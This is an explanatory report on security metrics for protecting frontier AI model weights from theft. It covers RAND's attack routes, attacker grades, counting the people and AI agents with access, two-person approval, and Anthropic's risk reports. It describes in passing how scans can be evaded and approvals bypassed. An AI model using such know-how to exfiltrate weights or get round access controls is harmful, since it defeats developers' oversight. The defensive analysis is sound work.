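# Information security metrics as key risk indicators for protecting frontier model weights

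## Model weights, the ways they are stolen, and what a key risk indicator is

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consist mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. Software then runs a user's text through the weights to produce an answer, so anyone with the weight file and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier models match or exceed the most capable models of their day, and their weights are the asset that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most need to keep to themselves.

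A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement that managers track because a change in it signals that a risk is rising. Banks and airlines have used such indicators for decades. AI developers do not yet know which security measurements, if any, would show a board that theft of the weights is becoming more likely.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study on which most later work builds, sets out the economic reason for concentrating on weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only computing time and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) to run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

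### The files and their copies

Developers of closed models do not publish file sizes. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes theft "non-trivial but possible". Openly released models give more precise figures. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights that take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Willison's earlier post, *DeepSeek V4* (2026), gives 865 gigabytes for the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's larger model and 160 gigabytes for its smaller one. All three models use a little over half a byte per weight. At two bytes per weight, a common format in training, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, so a thief who finds a compressed copy has far less data to transfer.

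Outsiders can also estimate the size of a closed model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) infers a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly, and gives estimates for 97 proprietary models. The estimates are rough, because among models that use only some of their weights for each token, total size accounted for about two thirds of the variation in factual knowledge.

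Size matters to a defender because it affects how long a theft takes. At one gigabit per second, transferring 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours, and 160 gigabytes about 21 minutes. At one megabit per second, the larger file would take nearly five months. For this reason, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a physical limit on the data leaving the systems that hold weights. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence has failed.

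No developer keeps just one copy. RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection:

- the clusters of chips that train the model;
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose);
- the company's own internal use;
- the public service that customers reach over the internet, often from a cloud partner's data centre;
- installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

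In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at some developers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops in 2025. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that later wrote the draft standard. Much of the spread of copies has a practical reason, since Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the model to answer queries), fine-tuning and research into the model's inner workings as jobs that need direct access to the weights. Laptop copies are harder to justify, and RAND's benchmark for even its second-lowest level of protection confines weights to servers.

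A developer cannot undo a theft of model weights. The thief takes a copy, leaving the original file in place, and can make more copies at no cost. As Thiergart pointed out, whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer added before release, including safety training. The developer can no longer see how people use the model either. The US telecommunications agency NTIA made that point about openly released weights, and it holds at least as well for stolen ones. NTIA did see some use for takedown requests against large or heavily used models, since these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, but such requests would help little if the thief is a government with its own data centres. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

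### Distillation and other losses that are not weight theft

Much of what the press calls the theft of AI models is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models; Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models that way. The dispute is over rivals who do it without permission. Toner cites an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Anthropic's models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of running distillation campaigns through proxy accounts. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, and Defense One's *China is trying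 to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) puts the amount taken at billions of tokens since 2024.

Distillation yields training data, which helps a rival speed up or skip some stages of building its own model. Toner told the senators that it cannot take a model wholesale. It also leaves different traces from weight theft. A distiller is a paying customer whose queries look odd in bulk, so the team that polices misuse of the service is the one that catches it, whereas a weight thief has to gain access to a file. A billion tokens of English text come to roughly four gigabytes, so a monitor designed to detect a terabyte of outgoing data would miss even a large distillation campaign. RAND did list distillation among the ways to obtain or mimic weights, but a narrower definition that excludes it is better for measurement, because a rise in blocked accounts is almost no evidence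 of whether the weight files are safe.

Know-how can also leak or be stolen separately from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its 2024 study, covers the techniques that make models better. Some of these can be explained in a sentence and can leak in a conversation at a party. A thief can use a stolen weight file at once, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply stolen know-how, which may then remain useful across several generations of models. A weight file also has a size, a location and a log of who opened it, so it is easier to measure than know-how that spreads by conversation.

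### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them, so RAND graded attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the same-numbered capacity. The figures below for people, time and money come from RAND, while the attackers are illustrations that fit its definitions.

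| Grade | Scale of the operation | A concrete attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying leaked passwords on staff accounts | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance criminal scanning many companies for an unpatched server | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
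| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled senior researcher with access to the model | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on one of its standard operations | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading cyber power that has made this developer a top priority | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

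Each grade describes a kind of operation, and one attacker can mount several kinds. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A developer's exposure can therefore rise by a grade because a foreign government decides to use a more capable operation, even if nothing changes inside the company. RAND grouped criminal gangs and insiders together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. A company could be strong against one and weak against the other, and a single SL3 label would not show the difference.

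The scale is a coarse measure. RAND listed safeguards for each level but said the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and deciding whether a company has reached a level still takes judgement. Levels also change slowly. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to obtain. A board can use a security level as a target to meet by a set date, but the level will not change from week to week when something goes wrong.

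### Risk indicators, control indicators and performance indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, is the fullest attempt to bring risk indicators into AI development. It starts from a risk tolerance, which is a limit on harm, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of damage. It then translates this limit into two kinds of measurement that staff can check. Key risk indicators are measurable signals that stand in for the risk, mainly what the model can do. Key control indicators (KCIs) measure how well the safeguards work.

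Each kind has thresholds, which are paired by if-then rules. A fictional example uses Cybench, a test of hacking skill. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must meet SL3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Suppose a thief who obtained the model would have a one-in-five chance of causing that much damage, and theft is the only way the damage could happen. The yearly chance of theft must then stay below 5%, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. If a more capable model raised the thief's chance to one in two, the limit on the chance of theft would drop to 2%. A developer that cannot meet the required control must halt development until it can.

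The middle step of that calculation is weak because nobody can yet say with confidence whether SL3 means a 2%, 5% or 20% chance of theft a year. Campos and colleagues concede that such links are hard to establish with present methods. They would prefer a continuous measure of how well a developer contains its weights, but where none exists they accept security levels, provided that outsiders audit them.

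A third kind, performance indicators, measures whether a team is getting through its work. Suppose a company requires a physical security key for every login to the systems holding weights. The share of those logins that used a key is a control indicator. The share of staff who attended training on the keys is a performance indicator, and it can reach 100% while the control fails. A rise in break-in attempts against those logins is a risk indicator in the strict sense, because it reflects the threat and would occur however good the keys were.

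By this standard, most of the metrics that security teams offer for weights are control indicators. They describe the state of the defences, such as how fast staff install fixes, how soon they spot an intruder and how far hired testers get. Boards still use them as risk indicators, which is reasonable when the threat is steady, because theft then becomes more likely as the defences weaken. But the threat can also rise while the defences stay the same, as when a developer finishes training a model worth stealing. Control metrics alone would miss that change, so a board pack also needs at least one line on what the models can do and one on who is trying to get in.

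Indicators can also be leading, which means they change before a loss, or lagging, which means they change only after it. A lagging count of credit-card fraud is useful because there will be more fraud next month and the bank can adjust. A count of stolen frontier models would stay at zero until a model had been stolen, which is too late for the count to help. The if-then rule also needs early warning, because controls take a long time to build. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, and even that would require years of preparation. A capability score that crosses its threshold in the week the model finishes training comes too late for this, so Campos and colleagues want developers to forecast the crossing before training begins.

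### A specimen indicator

An indicator becomes usable once someone has written down what it counts, who is responsible for it and what happens when it changes. Campos and colleagues suggest a risk register that records each risk's owner, indicators and action plan. The example below does this for stray copies of the weights. Each threshold is a value at which a named person must be told or must act. The threshold values are illustrative, and there is no record of past losses to derive them from.

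| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Unregistered weight copies |
| Definition | Files holding all or part of a protected model's weights on any machine that is not on the approved register |
| Unit | Number of copies, counted daily |
| Data source | Automated scan of company servers, cloud accounts and laptops, checked against the register; the scan also logs the share of machines it reached |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure security, by name |
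| Amber threshold | One copy or more, all on company servers and all found within the past 24 hours |
| Red threshold | Any copy on a laptop, a removable drive or an outside party's system; any copy still there after 24 hours; or a scan that reached under 95% of machines |
| Who is told | Amber: the chief information security officer, the same day. Red: the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee, within 24 hours |

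This too is strictly a control indicator, since it checks whether a rule about where weights may sit is holding.

### Four tests for any metric

A metric can be clearly defined and still not be worth a board's time. Four questions help to sort the candidates, and the example metric does well on some and badly on others.

1. **Does it move before the loss?** A forgotten copy on a research server may lie there for weeks before anyone takes it, and in that case the count gives real warning. An intruder who makes a copy in order to send it out gives almost none. A daily scan is no match for a transfer that takes 21 minutes.

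2. **Does it cover the real routes to the weights?** RAND catalogued 38 of them, and stray copies are one. A company could report zero for a year and then lose the model from an approved server, through an employee whose permission was entirely in order.

3. **Can staff measure it reliably?** A scan recognises weight files by name, size or digital fingerprint, and someone who splits, compresses or encrypts a file can defeat all three. The owner can also improve the figure without improving security, by adding each stray copy to the register. An independent team should be able to repeat the count and get the same answer.

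4. **Has anyone checked it against outcomes?** This would take a group of developers with known counts and a record of which of them later lost their weights. One or two known leaks are far too few. The record is probably incomplete as well: RAND observed that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, so some of the companies that a study counted as safe might already have lost their models.

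## Threat analysis by experts and the count of people who can reach the weights

Because there are only one or two known leaks, researchers have asked experts how a theft would probably happen and which safeguards would hinder it. RAND's 2024 study is the main example. One of its recommendations is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, which is easy to turn into a metric for a board. The reasoning is plausible, but a company's count can vary widely depending on whom it includes.

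### How RAND built its list of attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled its list of 38 routes to the weights from the interviews and published work. It normally included a route only if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack on a computer system. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely, or when several of them knew of cases that had never become public. The routes fall into nine groups.

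| Group | Routes | An example | Would a shorter access list help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that staff have not patched | Little |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | Yes, fewer accounts are worth stealing |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | A backdoor in the login software | No |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | No, but fewer copies would |
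| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the model's software run code | No |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the hardware | No |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device in a server room | Little |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information | Only if the list covers vendors' staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired | Yes, fewer people are worth recruiting |

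A shorter list therefore helps directly against about ten of the 38 routes.

The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each of the five grades of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation could carry out that step against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A step counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are RAND's judgement of the central expert opinion, excluding any opinions that known cases contradicted.

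The scores helped determine which safeguards belong at which security level. A defence against an attack route first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest grades of attacker and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled staff could reasonably ignore them.

### The measures RAND put first

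In a newsletter about the study, RAND highlighted actions that developers can take right away, including reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outside red teams to imitate likely attackers. In the study itself, RAND also emphasises moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems. It places that measure at SL2 because many other controls depend on it. It places cutting the number of authorised people at SL3, along with approval by more than one person and software that lets staff work with the weights without being able to copy them.

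RAND did not rank these measures by effectiveness, and its interviews would not have supported a ranking, because the experts agreed more about which safeguards belonged at each level than about which were most effective. They also disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

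The argument for cutting the number of people with access to the weights is that each one adds risk. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 2% for 20 people, 3.9% for 40 and 33% for 400. RAND's study contains no real figure for each person's chance, and no comparison of thefts before and after a company shortened its access list.

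Expert analysis can identify plausible causes of theft, but it cannot measure how much a safeguard reduces theft. The scores also have weaknesses as evidence about access. They describe an average company at SL1, so they are little help in judging whether a bribed employee would succeed at a developer with much stronger controls. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but their opinions varied widely on the human routes, which a shorter list of people with access is supposed to close. The 14 company staff knew the systems best, but they would also have to work under tighter access. In RAND's 2026 sequel, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated human routes highly feasible for every grade of attacker. That supports the concern about people, although the sequel deals with know-how rather than weights.

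### Counting everyone who can reach the weights

A useful count includes everyone who could obtain a copy of the weights, or could give themselves the means to, whether or not the company has authorised them to do so.

1. List the people whose accounts can open or copy the weight files. Cover every copy, and trace group permissions to the end, since a permission for "research" may apply to a group that contains three other groups.

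2. Add the people who can grant that access. An administrator who can edit the membership of a group is one step away from reading the files.

3. Add the administrators of the machines, the encryption keys and the build systems. Someone with full control of a server can often copy the weights from its memory while the model is running, and someone who controls the keys can decrypt a stolen file. A build system turns source code into the software that runs on the servers, so whoever controls it could slip in a few lines that send the weights elsewhere. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists mandatory review of production code among its planned controls on access to weights, which makes sense only if code is a way to reach them.

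4. List the automated accounts and AI agents that can read the weights, then add the people who can direct them. A public service needs at least one automated account that loads the weights. An AI agent that writes and runs training code may hold the same permissions as the engineer who started it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor. Accounts and agents belong in a separate total, because one account can run on thousands of machines at once.

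5. Add the cloud-provider and data-centre staff who administer the machines or can physically touch them. The developer cannot compile this figure from its own records and has to ask the provider.

6. Remove duplicates so that each person counts once. Record whether each person's access is standing or temporary, and how many people have to approve its use.

Suppose a developer tells its board that 40 people have authorised access to the weights of its best model. The figure is accurate but covers only the first step. The invented numbers below show what the other steps might add.

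| Group | People in the group | Not already counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct readers of the weights | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| People who can grant access | 18 | 12 | 52 |
| Administrators of machines, keys and build systems | 130 | 110 | 162 |
| People who direct automated accounts and AI agents | 95 | 60 | 222 |
| Cloud and data-centre staff | 150 | 150 | 372 |

The full count is 372 people, more than nine times the reported figure, and there might be another 85 automated accounts. These people pose different levels of risk. Someone with direct read access may need only one command to copy the file, whereas a data-centre technician would need skill, equipment and time alone with the server. A board should therefore see the separate rows as well as the total.

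### Standing access and two-person approval

Two companies with the same number of people who can reach the weights can differ greatly in their exposure. An intruder who takes over the account of an employee with standing access can start copying the weights immediately. If access is granted only temporarily, the intruder must first request it, which takes time and leaves a record that someone may notice. In October 2024 Anthropic set out plans to remove persistent high-privilege access to its weights. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason, respond to a prompt on a hardware device and obtain approval. They would then get the smallest necessary set of permissions for a limited time.

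With two-person approval, nobody can open the weights alone. On the earlier assumption of one compromise per thousand people a year, the chance that at least two out of 40 people are compromised in the same year is about 0.08%, compared with 3.9% for at least one. But if 400 people can all approve one another's requests, the chance of at least two compromises is about 6%, which is higher than the 3.9% for 40 people with no second approval.

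Those figures overstate how well two-person approval works, because they assume that compromises are independent and that approvers read what they approve. A spy who recruits one engineer may then recruit that engineer's friend. An honest but busy approver may accept a well-written request from a hijacked account without checking it carefully. An administrator who can switch off the approval system does not need a second person, so a company that reports two-person approval should also report how many people can bypass it.

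### How the count can fall while risk rises

A year later, the developer in the example reports that it has cut the number of authorised people from 40 to 15. The other 25 were researchers, who now run their experiments through an AI agent. The agent has standing access to the weights and runs whatever code its users submit. Ninety engineers who previously could not reach the weights can also submit code to the agent. The reported figure has fallen by more than 60%, but the full count has risen from 372 to 462. The access log is also less useful, because it now records the agent's name instead of the researcher's.

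RAND argued that narrow software interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. If 300 people can run approved experiments through an interface that never releases the weights, they may pose less risk than 40 people who can copy the file. The count should therefore separate people who can copy the weights from people who can only use them. Testers need to check that the interface prevents copying before the company moves anyone into the second category.

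### The dispute over cloud-provider staff

In November 2025 there was a public argument about whether to count a provider's staff under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain levels of capability. Under one set of safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, version 2.2 of the policy committed Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. State programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with state-level resources.

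That version took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about employees. Until then, according to Anthropic's log, the only insiders explicitly outside the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Here, "sophisticated" describes any insider, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covered insiders who neither have such access nor can request it, whom it classes as a "basic" risk.

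The employees on a full privileged-access list are roughly those the standard no longer covers, so each name the company adds to the list widens the exemption.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). His argument starts from the standard's coverage of corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude from their own data centres, which suggested that the weights were on many ordinary servers there. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, Habryka argued, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to those servers. It could alter the access logs, or direct a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice, and then extract the weights from memory. Habryka cited Anthropic's paper on protecting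 models in use as a sign that most data centres lacked the necessary defences.

Habryka did not think such a theft likely, estimating about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had promised to protect against a class of attacker without making an exception for the members of that class closest to the weights.

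Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, wrote that the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope, and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company with authorised access. Habryka answered that this reading would cover some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas most readers of the policy would have guessed 50 to 100.

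Karnofsky did not accept that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which is a much larger category. Karnofsky conceded that he had read it as authorised access to the weights themselves, was unsure why the wording was different, and promised to push for a clearer version. He later said that the standard does cover attacks by partner staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights.

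The policy's wording better supports Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate clause requires Anthropic to document how models in partners' data centres will meet the same criteria. The practical danger is harder to judge. Another participant noted that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that current hardware would still not withstand an attacker with unlimited physical access. Neither side had a published count of provider staff or a test of the servers that held Claude.

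Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In the July 2026 version, it commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the industry guard AI systems that could automate the work of top research teams against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and restrict everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation on its own.

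The estimates in the dispute differ by a factor of at least 20 because the two sides were counting different things. A developer can avoid this problem by giving three figures for each provider: staff with authorised access to the weights, staff with administrative control of the machines, and staff with physical access to them. If a provider refuses to supply a figure, the board should see "unknown" in that row rather than a misleading zero.

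### Companion measures

Three further measurements make it harder for a company to improve the headline number without improving security.

Access-days measure how much access people hold and how much of it they use. If 40 people have standing access throughout a 30-day month, they hold 1,200 access-days. Suppose the logs show that they opened the weights on 90 of those access-days. By switching to one-day grants, the company could cut the access-days held from 1,200 to 90. The headcount would stay at 40, but an intruder with a stolen account would be able to reach the weights much less often. Access-days do not measure how much anyone copied, which the company would control by limiting outgoing data.

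Unused permissions are those that nobody has exercised for a set period, such as 90 days. They are the easiest risk to remove, because withdrawing them interrupts no one's work. A few emergency accounts should go unused in a year without emergencies, so the company should list these separately with a named owner for each. Staff may also occasionally open the weights just to keep their access, so a fall in unused permissions is better evidence of progress when total permissions also fall.

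The share of access requests that approvers refuse gives some idea of whether they are paying attention. However, a refusal rate of zero could mean either that every request was proper or that nobody was reading them. To find out, the security team can submit test requests that should be refused, such as one with no stated reason or one for a model the applicant does not work on. If approvers accept 12 out of 20, the control is weak whatever the ordinary refusal rate. A sudden rise in refusals may mean that someone is probing the system, or only that a new team has not learned the rules. Deciding which applicants look suspicious is a separate task with its own problem of false alarms.

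### What a threshold could rest on

No one has data showing that theft becomes markedly more likely once a 31st or 301st person can read the weights. RAND's "low tens" is the closest thing to a published limit, but the people RAND interviewed disagreed about it. A board that adopts it should treat it as a policy choice.

Some thresholds can come from how the control works. Two-person approval fails if anyone can approve their own request, so the number of people who can do this should be zero, and finding even one is enough reason to alert the head of security. The same applies to automated accounts that can read the weights but have no named owner, and to people who still have standing permission to copy the weights after a company claims to have abolished it.

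A company can limit the number of people who can read the weights directly to those who need access for their work. If 22 people opened the weights in the past quarter and the company needs four emergency accounts, a limit of 26 is defensible and a list of 40 needs explaining. This limit does not reflect the chance of theft, but the company can calculate it from its own logs and an auditor can check it.

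The company's own baseline is the best available guide for the full count. A rule might require the head of infrastructure to explain any quarterly rise of more than 10%, and to tell the board before a new cloud provider receives a copy of the weights. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and the company should change it if it triggers every quarter or never triggers. The company should record each change, because otherwise managers could raise the limit whenever the count approaches it.

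## What AI developers report about their own weight security

A company can calculate most of its access figures from its own logs, but outsiders usually see only what it chooses to publish. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and the first two each include an appendix on the security of its weights. These appendices describe the company's safeguards but contain almost no measurements.

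### The ten controls in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten "notable" controls on access to the weights. The last column of the table below lists a suggested measurement for each control that would show whether it is working. Anthropic's appendix gives none of these figures.

| Control | What it does | A measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
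| Limits on outgoing data | Slow any transfer out of sensitive systems | Days a tester needs to send out a full copy unnoticed |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Share of improper test requests that approvers refuse |
| Approved software only | Stops employee devices from running any other program | Share of devices that enforce the rule |
| Hardware security keys | Make a password stolen through a fake login page useless on its own | Share of logins that used a key |
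| Approved devices only | Keep other devices from logging in to systems that hold weights | Successful logins from other devices |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights outside the company's perimeter | Copies found outside the perimeter |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Sessions that lasted longer |
| Network segmentation | Separates sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Routes between them that testers found |
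| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Share of simulated thefts that it flagged |
| Location rules | Reject privileged commands from unapproved networks | Test commands that got through |

Only two of the ten descriptions include a number: a second person must approve access, and privileged sessions last an hour. Both are settings that may not apply everywhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an earlier account of the same safeguards, said the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Exempting 200 accounts from an hourly login rule would make it much weaker, but the rule would look the same in the Risk Report.

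The 2025 document contains one measurement with a target. Anthropic anticipated in its security standard that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and the actual share was 5.2%. This figure measures the company's effort. It also includes "security-adjacent" roles, so whether the share reaches the 5% minimum could depend on which roles are counted. The February 2026 appendix does not update the figure.

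Anthropic also named measurements that would be more useful to a board. It wanted to see more clearly how promptly staff resolve exceptions, and to shorten the time it takes to discover and treat a risk after it appears, but it gave no values for either. It described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary, and expected them eventually to be low enough that an intruder would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. By February 2026 the company was describing the limits as making theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which does not indicate how low they are because almost any limit would do this.

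### What changed between February and August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on the 186-page document, lists the same ten controls and adds that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

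In February, only one control, two-person approval, had a note saying that Anthropic had removed some text. The increase from one to six could mean that the company had found more weaknesses, or that it had become more candid in the full version and so had more to redact from the public one. These explanations have opposite implications for the safety of the weights, and readers cannot tell from the number of redactions which is correct.

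The list of controls did not change between the two reports, although Anthropic carried out what it described as a company-wide effort to harden its defences in that period. The list therefore does not show whether the effort made a large difference. A company can report "network segmentation" whether it has separated two systems or two thousand, so a list of this kind is too coarse to serve as an indicator.

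The August report gives three reasons why protecting the weights is getting harder, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises them:

- Anthropic is adding computing capacity at several providers, and some have less mature security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so determined attackers are becoming more capable than the defences can reliably stop.
- Stricter customer checks, limits on accounts whose data Anthropic does not retain, and defences against distillation make it more expensive to get a model's output without safeguards. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

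These trends are closer to risk indicators in the strict sense than any of the listed controls, because they concern exposure and the threat. The first would be easy to measure by counting the sites and providers that hold weights. The third is a plausible argument about incentives, but Anthropic offers no data on whether blocked distillers turn to theft. If they do, a board should treat success in blocking distillation as a reason to watch the weight files more closely.

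On the attackers it excludes, including well-placed insiders and the most capable states, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

### The hardening effort of April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started an effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

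The company reported six results:

- It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.
- It required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.
- It retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services.
- It tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run.
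- It expanded monitoring of individual machines.

None of the six came with a number. A cut from 400 accounts to 390 would fit the first description as well as a cut from 400 to 40. That result also combines weights with customer data, so the whole reduction could be in accounts that never had access to weights. Blocking outgoing traffic by default is more informative without a figure because it is a clear change of rule, but its value depends on how many exceptions engineers have added, because each connection they allow is a possible way out for the weights.

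The figures Anthropic published describe the work that went into the effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. These criteria are probably the closest thing Anthropic has to thresholds for weight security, but it has not published them. The tasks may therefore have been easy, so the share of teams that completed them is only a performance indicator.

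Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic reported that while overhauling its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. That figure is unflattering, and it shows roughly how large the problem was. The post gives no comparable figure for the security results.

Anthropic's next public target, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic introduces this goal by observing that security depends on the weakest link, which is a good reason to distrust a target based on a majority. If the company finished 36 of 40 improvements but the other four covered the routes a thief was most likely to use, it would meet its target while its weights remained easy to steal. A better target would require all the most serious improvements and a stated share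 of the rest.

The roadmap is more useful for its dates, which help outsiders track delays and partial completion without learning how to attack anything. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet, from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader list. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and broadly met the goal, although it had spent little effort on the corresponding physical security.

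### The pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends) and the security of its weights. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

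This resembles the if-then rule that Campos and colleagues proposed. It is also good evidence that Anthropic's management takes the shortfall seriously. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The passage announcing the delay gives the month in which Anthropic expects to resume, but no security level, metric or threshold for the higher standard it must meet first. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will not know whether the company met that standard or simply reached the planned date. Six weeks is enough time to withdraw permissions and close network connections but too short for new buildings or chips, so the standard presumably concerns software and procedures.

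### How other companies' frameworks compare

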